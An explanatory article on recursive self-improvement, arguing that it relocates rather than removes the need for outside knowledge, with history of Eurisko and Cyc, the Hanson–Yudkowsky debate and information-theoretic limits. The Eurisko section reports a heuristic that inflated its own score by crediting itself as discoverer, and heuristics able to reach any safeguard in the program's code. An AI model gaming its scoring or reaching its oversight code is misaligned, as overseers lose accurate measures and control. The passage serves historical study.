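# Recursive self-improvement and the need for learned knowledge

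## What does it mean to say that self-improvement only moves the need for knowledge?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI improves the systems or methods that produce AI, and the improved AI then does the same job better. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) contains the best-known argument that this process could run very far. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than any human could. That machine could design a better one still, an "intelligence explosion" would follow, and humans would not need to invent anything more.

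In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out the premises of the argument for an intelligence explosion and found that it depends mostly on one of them, the proportionality thesis, which says that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail. In Chalmers's example, a 10% gain yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if this continued forever, the compounded gains would level off about 21% above the starting point, so there would be no intelligence explosion.

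Chalmers also offers a version of the argument that doesn't rely on a single quantity called intelligence, which makes it more useful for questions about knowledge. It requires a capacity G that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a capacity H that people care about. If G explodes, H also explodes, but only to the extent that H is correlated with G. Chalmers leaves the extent of that correlation an open question for each H.

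Suppose an AI perfects its own training code and must then prepare the accounts of a particular plumbing parts wholesaler. Good's argument gives a reason to expect the AI to get better at writing training code, but it doesn't explain how the AI would find out what the wholesaler owns, owes and sold.

Recent definitions make the gap easier to see. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, write one round of improvement as

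Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ ; Φₖ)

where X is the thing under improvement, I is the "improver" (whatever proposes, tests and applies changes) and Φ is feedback. A system can get better at its tasks for many rounds while I stays fixed. The process becomes recursive when I itself is among the things that improve. Peter Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, asks for more: each successor must be able to make a comparable further improvement with less work than its predecessor needed. Neither definition removes Φ. It comes from people, from the environment or from another AI's judgement, and the improver, however good, has to work with what arrives.

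The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* distinguishes between an AI that trains a successor from scratch and one that rewrites its own structure and keeps its memories. Only the first resembles current practice, and a successor trained from scratch has to learn everything again from data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* is about the first kind. The company reserves “recursive self-improvement” for an AI that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy, and its staff wrote in 2026 that they had not reached that point.

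### Where knowledge enters a model

I. J. Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and today's leading models are vast artificial neural networks. The learning algorithm is the procedure that turns data into a trained model, and it holds almost no facts about the world. Learned knowledge is the facts, skills and regularities that the trained model has acquired. They are stored in its weights, which are the strengths of a huge number of connections.

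*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual stages of building a model. Developers first collect and filter an immense number of examples from across the internet. In pretraining, the model works through billions or trillions of these examples. A language model predicts how a text continues, and the algorithm adjusts its weights after each error. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. At this stage the model learns from what people have written down and that developers can get, which includes accounting textbooks but almost certainly not the wholesaler's ledger.

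Developers then post-train the model. They may fine-tune it on demonstrations, in which case the knowledge comes from whoever provided them. Or they may use reinforcement learning, which trains the model by trial and reward. In one form, people rate the model's answers, so their preferences are the input. Another form scores the answers with a verifier, a procedure that reliably checks whether an answer is right, such as a test suite for a program. Here the model produces its own attempts, but the task and the verifier come from outside. Developers also use synthetic data, produced by an AI or a simulator, which reduces human labour.

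A model can also gain knowledge after training by searching the web, opening files and querying databases, so it can read about a firm that appeared nowhere in its training data. Developers also update their systems with feedback from users. A better learning algorithm would learn more from each of these inputs, perhaps far more, but it would not produce the information they contain, such as the entries in a firm's ledger.

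### The critique, and one set of accounts

A designer has at least three ways to build a machine that can do accounts. The first is to write in the rules and facts by hand. Chalmers calls this direct programming and imagines it coming with a database of world knowledge. The second is to build a learner and expose it to what Chalmers calls "the right sort of environment". The designer then doesn't have to know the facts, but the environment has to contain them. The third is to build an AI that builds the learner. Then no person has to invent the learning algorithm either, but the new learner still needs something to learn from.

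The relocation critique, a label coined for this reference, is the claim that self-improvement changes where knowledge must come from without removing the need for it. Versions of it appear throughout the work of the AI researcher Douglas Lenat and the debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In this basic form, the critique leaves open how much knowledge a task needs, how much of that the AI already has, and how long the rest would take to collect.

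The wholesaler's accounts give it some content. Suppose the AI's training code is now as good as training code can be.

| What the accounts require | How the AI can get it |
|---|---|
| Totals, depreciation under a stated rule, a check that debits equal credits | Compute it from records in hand |
| Accounting standards, tax law, the manual for the bookkeeping software | Read it; the text is public |
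| The ledger, bank statements, supplier contracts, last year's accounts | Read it, if the wholesaler opens its files |
| Whether the valves on the stock list are on the shelf and fit to sell | Observe it; somebody has to look |
| Whether a builder who is four months late will pay | Observe it; ask, then wait |
| Why the bookkeeper posts one supplier's rebates a month late | Observe it or ask; nobody wrote it down |
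| Whether the auditor accepts the result | Observe it, after submitting the accounts |

Items can move between these rows. A camera in the warehouse lets the AI read a stock count. A strong reasoner might infer from ten years of payments that the builder nearly always pays in the fifth month, and so compute a decent estimate of what it would otherwise have to wait to learn. Much of the later dispute is about how far such inference can go.

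A test of AI accounting gives some evidence about the first three rows. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) gave nine leading models 160 tasks, such as reconciling accounts and posting transactions, along with an accounting system, spreadsheets and PDFs. The best model in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 56.4%. Scores rose as the testers raised the spending limit from $1 to $50, so more computation helped. Mercor, the company that built the test, reports in *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* that 79.2% of that model's failures were mainly due to reasoning, and warns that better retrieval alone will not fix them. A better model could avoid these failures without new facts about the firm. But each firm in the test is fictional and frozen at the end of a month. A model can't inspect its warehouse or telephone its builder, so the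 scores provide no evidence about the last four rows.

### Three claims that often travel as one

People who make the relocation critique tend to make one of three claims, and to shift between them. The claims differ considerably in what they would rule out.

The logical claim is that information about the world must come from outside the system. This is hard to deny, since no amount of thought will settle whether a particular box of valves exists. But the claim alone limits practical gains much less than it seems to, because much of what people want requires computation rather than new information. Sunehag distinguishes the two with separate measures. The algorithmic complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and its computational depth is the least computation needed to produce it from a program nearly that short. An output can have very low complexity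 and enormous depth. For example, a table of perfect play for chess endgames follows entirely from the rules of chess, but producing it takes a great deal of computation.

Sunehag's most striking case is from September 2026, when roughly 10,000 OpenAI agents worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Without measuring any fluid, they proved that the three-dimensional equations, with a smooth forcing term, can develop a singularity in finite time. The agents had learned their mathematics from human texts, so they had the outside knowledge at the start, and the 88 hours added computation. The logical claim would limit an AI only where it lacks the knowledge it needs and can't derive it from what it has. Theorems about information define that boundary more exactly, but whether they rule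 out large gains is a separate question.

The economic claim is that outside information exists or could exist, but is slow or costly to get. If so, this limits the pace of practical gains, though prices and delays change. Transformer's article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, compared with tens of billions on computation. Even with money, some of what they need takes time to get. Peter McIntyre, who runs Trajectory Labs, which builds RL environments (simulated tasks with built-in scoring, for reinforcement learning), told Transformer that a shortage of human experts holds the work back. Thinking Machines, an AI company, makes a stronger claim in a passage that the blogger DBx (2026) quotes from the *Wall Street Journal*. It describes productive knowledge as "tacit, local, fleeting" and privately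 held by people who acquired it by working, and compares gathering it for one central intelligence to central planning.

For the wholesaler, the obstacle may simply be permission to use its data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from a research group that generally expects rapid progress, concedes that the winning sales pitch to businesses today is a promise never to train on their data. It also concedes that to learn skills specific to one person's job, the AI would have to "shadow" that person. Both obstacles take time to overcome, though a contract could remove the first.

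The practice claim, that skill comes only from doing the task and getting real feedback, is stronger still. Tom Reed (2026) makes the fullest case for it in *The Goodhart Singularity*. Reed argues that for most work, the texts that models train on contain descriptions, commentary and advice, but no record of the steps people took to do the job. Training on them is like training a chess program on chess commentary instead of games. Coding is the big exception, because the text is the work itself. If Reed is right, an AI that could read every accounting textbook ever printed, free and in an afternoon, would still not be good at the wholesaler's accounts. It would have to learn by doing them, and it would have few chances to practice because the wholesaler closes its books only twelve times a year.

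The practice claim is too strong, because some practice is pure computation. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, mastered chess in four hours by playing games inside a computer. The rules of chess determine who won each game, so its feedback was reliable. The claim is more convincing where no such verifier exists. An AI can check overnight whether ten million practice ledgers balance, but not whether an auditor would have signed them. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), on AI systems that forecast events, argues that data a model generates for itself lack an external ground truth and can reinforce its biases, so the system has to act, see what happens and learn from that.

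Of the three claims, the practice claim would constrain recursive self-improvement most, because it would tie growth in each skill to the speed of events outside the data centre. The more practice carries over from one setting to another, the weaker this constraint would be. For example, an accountant who has closed the books of other wholesalers does not need years of practice at a new one.

### Two views of the pace

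Hardly anyone in the current dispute denies the logical claim. People disagree about the other two claims, and this reference names the two resulting positions the data-bound view and the algorithm-led view. On the data-bound view, how fast new real-world data is acquired sets the pace of capability growth. On the algorithm-led view, better learning algorithms and more computation can greatly increase capabilities with little new real-world data.

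Reed holds the first view. He thinks an AI that perfected its training code in isolation would start work at the wholesaler much like a well-read beginner, and that most skills outside coding will arrive only as companies use AI across the economy. Forethought holds the second, and relies on the distinction between learning algorithms and learned knowledge. A network trained on chess is poor at Go, but the learning algorithm behind AlphaZero mastered both games. Forethought therefore expects the self-improving AI to invent a learner with very high sample efficiency, meaning one that needs little data to reach a given level of skill. The AI would not need to know the wholesaler's business already, because that learner could learn the accounts from as few examples as a human trainee, or fewer. Transformer's article similarly describes the core disagreement as one over how much real-world data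 an AI needs, and finds that the two sides argue more about when than about whether.

Forethought divides "more data" into quantity, quality and coverage, a division it credits to Herbie Bradley, whom Reed also cites as an early proponent of the data-bound position. Quantity means more of what the developer already has, quality means better demonstrations of the same skills, and coverage means data on knowledge and skills not yet represented. For an AI trained on the finished accounts of a thousand companies, another thousand sets would add quantity. Replacing average accounts with ones by the best practitioners would improve quality. A step-by-step record of how an accountant turned a box of invoices into finished accounts would add coverage, as would any data about the plumbing wholesaler.

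Self-improvement helps with quantity, quality and coverage unequally. A more sample-efficient learner needs less data. An AI can also raise quality to some extent by thinking longer about each demonstration and discarding the ones that fail a check. Coverage is the hardest to improve this way. If the training data contain nothing on why the bookkeeper posts those rebates late, even a learner a thousand times more efficient can't learn the reason until somebody lets it ask.

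## Where did the argument come from, and how did its first test cases turn out?

In 1950 Alan Turing estimated how much work it would take to write out a mind by hand. Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might manage it, "if nothing went into the wastepaper basket". *Self-improving AI* (Hall, 2007) quotes the passage along with Turing's shortcut, which was to program the mind of a child and then educate it. Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and so might be easy to program.

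John Storrs Hall, who writes on AI and nanotechnology, estimates that raising the child machine would take part of one adult's time for twenty years. That is less than 1% of the labour of Turing's sixty programmers. Nearly all of the saving comes from moving knowledge from the program into the lessons, which somebody still has to give. Turing's plan therefore already contains the relocation critique, though he presented the move as an advantage.

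A child machine only has to learn, but the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI began as a field, also listed self-improvement among its seven topics for study. Progress was poor. By Hall's account, programs that learned from experience couldn't learn anything outside a predefined area, and programs with a general scope "learned" only when somebody programmed them. Hall thinks Douglas Lenat's programs AM and Eurisko came closest to the kind of learning people wanted.

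### How AM and Eurisko worked

AM, a program from 1976, searched for new ideas in elementary mathematics. Lenat gave it 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb about what is worth trying, and some concepts from the theory of finite sets. According to Lenat and Brown's *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1983), some heuristics steered the program towards promising topics and experiments, and others scored the results for usefulness and "interestingness". AM added new concepts to its stock, so the heuristics could work on those too.

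AM stored each concept as a short LISP program that tested whether something was an example of it. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) gives the example of "set of sets", whose test checked that a thing was a set and that everything in it was also a set. To generalise the concept, AM could replace "set" with "list" in the code and assume that the result defined something. It would then look for examples and for patterns among them. Surprisingly often, this nearly blind editing produced a worthwhile concept. AM got from sets to arithmetic, and then to the fact that every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way. Lenat later discounted the step to arithmetic because the starting concepts already included the "bag", a set that allows repeats, which is the natural way to represent the numbers that go into a sum.

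AM's concepts (X in the notation of Liu and colleagues) multiplied, but its heuristics (the improver, I) stayed as Lenat had written them. Lenat built Eurisko to change the heuristics as well. It stored every heuristic in the same format as a mathematical concept, so heuristics could operate on other heuristics.

In one such round, Eurisko followed a general heuristic to generalise any operation that had often succeeded. A heuristic called H12 qualified, so Eurisko loosened H12's test for when it might be relevant by replacing an AND with an OR. The new version passed its test far more often but was actually relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One that survived was a rule never to replace AND with OR in the conditions of a heuristic. This is recursive improvement in a small but real sense, since the program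 had changed how it would make later changes.

Eurisko's most famous result came from a war game, the Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron. Each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. A ship has about 50 parameters with roughly ten possible values each, which allows about 10⁵⁰ designs for a single ship. Lenat typed in 146 concepts that described the game, and a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. Eurisko then altered the fleet, simulated a battle between two versions and listed the differences between winner and loser. From these it proposed several design rules that could each explain the result, and checked them against earlier battles. If more than one rule survived, it designed fleets that followed one and broke the others, and simulated more battles. It then used the winning rules to narrow the next round of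 changes.

After 1,300 hours of computing, Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons. It won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a new fleet.

The knowledge behind these wins came from the rule book and from Lenat, and the simulated battles added computation. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard, so that the first hit still left enough people to run the ship. This was a discovery about the rule book, and Lenat thought that little of what Eurisko found would apply to real navies. He also concluded that a discovery program can't get beyond the knowledge that went into its simulator.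 Given a simulator of Newtonian physics, it might find Newton's laws or Lagrange's version of them, but never Einstein's. This is the logical claim from the previous section, and Lenat made it in the same paper that reported the two victories.

Lenat also gave Eurisko feedback. According to the journalist George Johnson, he left the program running each night and came back in the morning to read the results, encourage the more fruitful conjectures and weed out mistakes. Lenat credited himself with 60% of the 1981 win and Eurisko with 40%, and added that neither could have won alone.

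### Why they ran out of steam

Good's argument depends on a machine that gets better at designing machines, and Eurisko did badly at this. It could edit the concepts that made up its control loop, but Lenat reports that these edits always led to bugs. A heuristic called H59 also rose to nearly the highest possible score, and Lenat found that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a valuable new conjecture appeared. The heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might add, so he eventually had to put a small core of code beyond their reach.

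Eurisko did better on ordinary subjects. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, it produced a thousand candidate concepts, of which 200 were interesting and 11 were valuable new heuristics. None of the 11 was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory, the kind AM had failed to find. Lenat and Brown attribute AM's limits to its inability to find new, powerful heuristics for each field it opened up. AM had entered number theory with rules of thumb that Lenat had written for sets.

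Lenat also explains why such heuristics were hard to find. LISP is closely tied to mathematics, so many useful mathematical ideas are very short LISP programs, and editing one has a fair chance of producing another useful idea. As AM built on its own results, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same edits mostly produced useless definitions.

Heuristics were harder to edit from the start, because their conditions or actions could run to more than a page of code. When Lenat applied AM's methods to them, the new heuristics were almost always useless or harmful. Over six years, Lenat's team broke the heuristics into dozens of small labelled slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and the edits began to work again. By then Eurisko was also proposing some new kinds of slot, about one for every seven heuristics it found, but people had done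 much of the redesign that made its self-improvement possible.

In 1983, Lenat mainly blamed the way the programs represented their knowledge. He even wrote that a suitable representation was more necessary than discovering new heuristics. This criticism is more about the programs' design than about missing facts.

### Lenat's second diagnosis, and Cyc

Four years later Lenat gave a different answer. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) say that AM and Eurisko probably had enough methods but were doomed by how little knowledge they started with. They compare the programs to a campfire that dies out because it is small and too far from the trees. They call the problem a Catch 22: if you know little to begin with, "don't expect to learn a lot quickly".

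Their case rests on what they call the Knowledge Principle, that competence comes primarily from specific knowledge of the task. Edward Feigenbaum, Lenat's co-author, had helped to build Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory data. For the formula C₂₀H₄₃N, Dendral had to find every arrangement of atoms that fitted. The more chemistry the builders gave it, the fewer arrangements it had to consider:

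| Knowledge in use | Candidate structures |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| Also the valences of atoms | 14,715,814 |
| Also rules for reading mass spectra | 1,284,792 |
| Also first principles of chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Also rules for reading nuclear magnetic resonance data | 1 |

A computer 43 million times as fast could have made up for the missing knowledge of chemistry by brute-force search, but Lenat and Feigenbaum point out that in 1965 it was simpler to ask a chemist. This matters for the whole dispute because it means that computation can replace some knowledge, though the amount required may be impractical in one decade and practical a few decades later. The substitution works only where the candidates can be listed and checked.

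Lenat and Feigenbaum then make a more contestable claim, that only a small part of knowledge can be generalised across subjects without losing most of its power. An AI therefore can't rely on a few excellent general methods alone. It also needs a great deal of common sense, both to fall back on and to draw analogies from in unexpected situations. Without it, they write, a program for diagnosing skin diseases might decide that an old car with reddish spots has measles.

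They were hopeful about machine learning in the long run. They drew the rate of learning by discovery as a curve that keeps rising, because the more a system knows, the faster it can find out more. They thought every existing program knew so little that it was still on the part of the curve that looks flat. They proposed entering a broad base of knowledge by hand until the system could learn faster by reading. Once it had taken in what humanity knew, it would have to do its own research. They said nobody would find out whether discovery would speed up or slow down after that until a program got there.

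Lenat and Feigenbaum anticipate the data-bound view more directly in another passage. They write that a million people working on a cure for cancer would not find one in a fifth of a second, because each experiment takes months or years, only a moderate number are promising at any time, and their results determine which ones to do next.

Cyc, which Lenat had started in 1984, was meant to supply the base. The staff went through an encyclopedia sentence by sentence and wrote down what the author had assumed every reader knew. If a plant burns coke to turn ore into metal, for instance, the metal must be worth more than the coke or the ore. Lenat and Feigenbaum guessed that under a million "frames", or structured entries, would improve performance significantly, and that the work would take about two person-centuries, $50 million and one decade. They defended the small number by arguing that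 a million is about all that people know.

AM and Eurisko provided rather thin evidence for this second diagnosis. The obvious experiment would have been to give Eurisko several times as much knowledge, leave everything else alone and see whether it went further. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure for AI because nobody had done the follow-up studies that would explain its successes and failures. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, notes that AM had seemed to promise super-intelligent machines but that "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared". That outcome fits both of Lenat's explanations equally well. Dendral is better evidence that knowledge helps a program perform, but it doesn't show that knowledge helps a program learn, because people had supplied its knowledge of chemistry.

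Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, reports that a person-century of work had produced about 100,000 general concepts and a million handwritten axioms, from which the system had inferred millions more. Most of that time had gone into writing knowledge down. After a decade, the system had not yet taken over this work by reading.

### The "bootstrap fallacy"

By 2007, when Hall wrote, repeated failures had led some people in AI and cognitive science to call the belief that a machine could keep improving itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall agrees that many programs can't do this, but asks whether any possible program could. He uses "universality" for the level of ability, if there is one, at which a program can improve itself indefinitely.

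The best theoretical argument for a limit concerns inductive bias, the assumptions a learner uses to get from the examples it has seen to cases it hasn't. A learner with no assumptions has no reason to prefer one prediction to another. Strong assumptions let a learner learn quickly from little data, but only where they are right. According to Hall, sceptics conclude that any learner fast enough to be useful must be narrow, so a universal learner is impossible. Eurisko fits this argument well. The way it edited code strongly biased it towards ideas that are short in LISP, which helped in elementary mathematics and almost nowhere else.

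Hall replies by pointing to the scientific community. A scientist has a limited memory, a limited life and usually a fixed outlook, but science as a whole seems to have no upper bound on what it can learn. When one person's bias is wrong, somebody else tries a different one, and in time the community finds a bias that fits some part of reality. Hall argues that if people can build a machine with human-level intelligence, they can build one that emulates the whole community. He concludes that universality is possible and that at least one example of it exists.

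This is a good answer to the claim that learning must hit a ceiling, but a much weaker answer to the relocation critique, because science is far from a closed system. Scientists learn by observing the world, so an artificial community of them would also need telescopes, laboratories and patients, and would have to wait for results. Hall doesn't make quite this point, but he expects any takeoff to be slower than people have imagined, partly because it would require a whole community of AIs at the level of research scientists, and partly because theories take time to develop and put into practice.

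### Hanson and Yudkowsky draw opposite lessons

In 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about what would happen if an AI began to improve itself. Yudkowsky expected that at some point one AI would far surpass everything else within weeks or hours, which both men called "foom". Hanson expected growth to be fast but spread across the whole economy. Much of the argument was about "architecture", the general design of a mind, and "content", what the mind has accumulated. These correspond roughly to the learning algorithm and learned knowledge.

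Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about Eurisko. Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and that Lenat, its author, had since been "wasting his life on Cyc". He thought Eurisko lacked insight, "the type of abstract knowledge that lets humans fly through the search space". Hanson replied that anyone who admired Eurisko so much should take Lenat's conclusion seriously. He summed up that conclusion as "architecture is overrated", and added that AIs "learn slowly now mainly because they know so little". On that view, an AI that rewrote its own design would be improving the less important part, and Hanson wrote that "architecture being overrated would make architecture-based fooms less plausible."

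Yudkowsky didn't think the limits on Eurisko or Cyc would apply to an AI that could redesign its own cognition. He called recursive self-improvement the "sharpest break-with-the-past" in his case for foom. He also denied that Cyc contained much knowledge, and proposed testing this by replacing every English name in a system with a random string and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play exactly as before. Cyc might still have a usable concept of the number four, but he called the rest of it "bogus", since its entries about the world would be empty tokens.

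Yudkowsky's missing ingredient, insight, is by his own description a kind of knowledge, so he and Hanson were partly arguing about what kind of knowledge AI needed. Yudkowsky thought that perhaps ten deep and general insights, and possibly only one or two, separated existing AI from a machine that could take off. Hanson thought that big insights are rare and that useful tools need thousands of small ones. Lenat and Feigenbaum's contestable claim that most knowledge loses its power when generalised would settle the matter in Hanson's favour if it were true.

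Yudkowsky and Hanson also interpreted human history differently. Yudkowsky pointed out that humans outcompete animals that have been competing for millions of years longer, and attributed this to brain architecture. Hanson imagined a group of humans with somewhat better brains, left alone in a forest. He argued that the rest of humanity would still beat them because it could draw on a vast base of accumulated culture.

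### How the predictions turned out

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. Hanson expected serious AI projects to import its knowledge, but today's leading models don't need it. By 2011 Hanson conceded that Cyc still didn't learn fast and that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format. He had also expected AIs to be able to use Cyc well before they could use "random human writings". A commenter asked at the time whether an AI might skip the curated database and use Wikipedia, Google Books and the open web instead, which is more or less what happened.

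The result also counts against Lenat and Feigenbaum's plan. They had written that a system could not reach the point where learning takes off by learning alone, so people would have to build the first knowledge base by hand. They listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the vain hopes of their field. Large neural networks then learned to read without any such base. Turing's notebook analogy fits these networks rather well, since their learning algorithms are short and their weights initially hold no knowledge.

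But filling the blank sheets took an enormous amount of human writing. This supports Hanson's and Lenat's view that content matters, though not Lenat's method. Yudkowsky has cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that mastered Go without learning from human games, as evidence that accumulated human knowledge counts for little. Hanson answered that his view had always allowed for narrow tools advancing quickly without much content. That answer is fair, but it leaves open how many valuable skills are narrow in this sense.

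Hanson's view of computation held up better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky guessed that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or maybe even 1996. Hanson wrote that AI succeeds when hardware gets cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". The computation used in the largest training runs doubled roughly every six months from 2012 to 2020. People who side with Yudkowsky object that hardware was not the only thing missing. They argue that engineers in 2008 would have got a long way with the machines they had if they had also had today's research papers. Nobody can run that experiment, and how much algorithms, data and computation each contributed is a question for later evidence.

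It is harder to say whether Yudkowsky or Hanson was right about generality. One fairly simple design, the transformer, now handles text, images and speech, and Yudkowsky says this is closer to what he expected than to what Hanson did. Several readers of the debate agree, because Hanson's admiration for Cyc suggests he expected each skill to need a lot of custom engineering. But it is hard to find a passage from the debate in which Yudkowsky clearly predicts that simple designs would generalise so widely. He did predict that a few insights would be enough, but much of the progress since then looks more like the accumulation of small improvements that Hanson described.

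Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about whether AIs could pass knowledge to one another, which matters for any AI that builds its own successor. Yudkowsky thought that even two AIs of the same design would in effect think in different languages. Hanson expected designs to converge and sharing to become easy. Designs did converge, and developers routinely reuse parts of one trained network in another. But Hanson's critics point out that averaging the weights of two models generally works only if they share a starting point, and that developers mostly train new models from scratch and discard what the old ones learned. A model can still teach another through the text it writes, but this is slower than copying.

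None of this decides the main question of 2008. Human researchers designed the general learners that beat Cyc, so the learners' success is evidence about architecture and content but only weak evidence about what happens when an AI redesigns itself. Their success does show that a better learning algorithm can change which sources of knowledge are usable. Cyc's staff had to write common sense in a formal language at the rate of a million axioms per person-century. A neural network could learn much of the same knowledge from text that people had written for one another and already put online. The need for knowledge moved, as it must according to the relocation critique, but this time it moved to a source that took very little extra human work to use.

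## Do theorems about information rule out large gains without new data?

In the strictest test of self-improvement, an AI would receive no new data but could work on itself with no time limit. Several theorems limit what it could end up with. Sceptics of recursive self-improvement have cited most of them, usually to support stronger claims than the theorems prove.

### Processing adds no information about the world

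The data-processing inequality is the simplest of these results. Mutual information, written I(X;Y), is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X, on average. If Z depends on X only through Y, then

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y)

For the plumbing wholesaler, let X be the actual stock on the shelves, Y the stock records and Z any report that an AI writes after studying the records. The report can't contain more information about the shelves than the records do. This is true for any computer and any method, including randomized ones. The limit assumes only that the AI has no information about X except what it gets from Y, so it no longer applies if the AI looks even once through a warehouse camera.

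A second bound uses algorithmic complexity, or shortest-program length, written K. Take a program p that runs without any input. Anyone can describe its complete state after t steps with the instruction "run p for t steps and print the memory". That description needs p itself, the number t and a few fixed words, so

K(state after t steps) ≤ K(p) + log₂ t + smaller terms

After 10³⁰ steps, log₂ t is about 100 bits, roughly the size of a dozen typed characters. Even those bits come from whoever chose t. If p includes its own stopping rule, the log₂ t term disappears.

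The computer scientist Matt Mahoney applied this kind of bound to recursive self-improvement. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) reports his result that the complexity of the nth version grows no faster than log n. Yampolskiy infers that only a "very limited amount of knowledge gain" would be possible in practice.

That inference works only if knowledge and algorithmic complexity are the same thing, and AlphaZero suggests they aren't. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rules of chess and AlphaZero's learning algorithm are both short. The trained network therefore has low algorithmic complexity, although it fills megabytes and plays better than any human. By this measure AlphaZero learned almost nothing, so algorithmic complexity is a poor guide to what people want from an AI.

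### Powerful predictors must be complex

Shane Legg proved a limit on general predictors in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). A predictor reads the bits of a sequence so far and guesses the next one. It has learned the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg allows the predictor unlimited data and computation.

The proof takes any predictor and constructs a program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each bit it predicts. The predictor is therefore wrong every time, and the program is only a few lines longer than the predictor. So a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n.

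Together with the log₂ t bound, this limits closed self-improvement. In t steps, a closed program of complexity k can't turn itself into a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity much above k + log₂ t.

But very little of practical interest lies above that ceiling. Legg also proved that one short, fixed predictor can learn every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, for all large enough n. It runs every program up to n bits long for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and predicts the next bit using the first program whose output matches the bits so far. The sequences that require a complex predictor are, in Legg's words, "practically impossible to compute", so no ordinary computer could have produced more than the start of one.

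The short predictor is also unusable in practice, because after only fifty bits it would need around 2¹⁰² steps to make its next guess. People want a predictor that works well on ordinary problems in a reasonable time, and Legg's theorem puts no limit on how much a self-improving AI could gain in that kind of prediction.

The relocation critique is also supported by Legg's observation that a simple predictor can learn sequences far more complex than itself if the complexity comes from the data. For example, a short program that looks for repeats will learn a sequence of a thousand random bits repeated forever, but only after it has read all thousand bits.

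### No free lunch, and the search for a search

David Wolpert and William Macready published the no-free-lunch theorems, which are about search, in 1997. If a million closed boxes each hold a number, and every possible way of filling them is equally likely, the numbers already seen give no clue about the rest. Every search method that never reopens a box therefore does equally well when averaged over all the fillings. Yampolskiy lists this result among the obstacles to searching the space of possible minds.

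In the 2010 paper *The Search for a Search*, William Dembski and Robert Marks, two advocates of intelligent design, applied the idea to the search for a search method. Their argument is probably the closest thing in mathematics to the relocation critique. Suppose a blind search finds its target with probability p and a better method finds it with probability q. They call log₂(q/p) the better method's "active information" and ask how hard it would be to find such a method.

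In the simplest version, someone picks a search method blindly from a space of methods that succeed with probability p on average. At most a fraction p/q of them can succeed with probability q or more. Suppose the target is one box in a million, and a good method finds it at least half the time. Then at most two methods in a million are good, and picking one takes at least 18.9 bits of luck or knowledge. The search itself takes 1 more bit, so the total is at least the 19.9 bits needed to find the box directly. An AI that improved its search method in this way would shift work from the search to the choice of method without reducing the total.

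The arithmetic is correct, but the average is over problems with no structure, or over methods with no relation to the problem. Nearly all the ways of filling a million boxes are patternless noise. In a world like that, neither people nor machines could learn anything from experience. Real problems tend to share regularities. Similar designs usually perform similarly, and the same causes recur. A search method that exploits these regularities beats blind search on a great many problems.

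Dembski and Marks can still ask where the knowledge of those regularities came from. For a model trained on the internet, much of it came from human writing, and the model already has it. An improver can also test new methods on old problems before relying on them, so it doesn't have to choose blindly. The theorem doesn't determine how much further an improver can get with existing knowledge.

### Zenil on training with a model's own output

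The computer scientist Hector Zenil makes the most direct attack on recursive self-improvement in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (2026). Let P be the distribution of real data and Q the distribution of a model's output. The next model learns to imitate the mixture

αP + (1 − α)Q

where α is the share of fresh real data. If α stays fixed above zero and the model can represent any distribution, the sequence of models converges on P, however small α is. Trouble starts when α falls to zero. Each model then learns from a finite sample of N outputs from its predecessor. Things with a probability well below 1/N usually fail to appear in the sample, and the next model may treat them as impossible. Variety drains away from one generation to the next.

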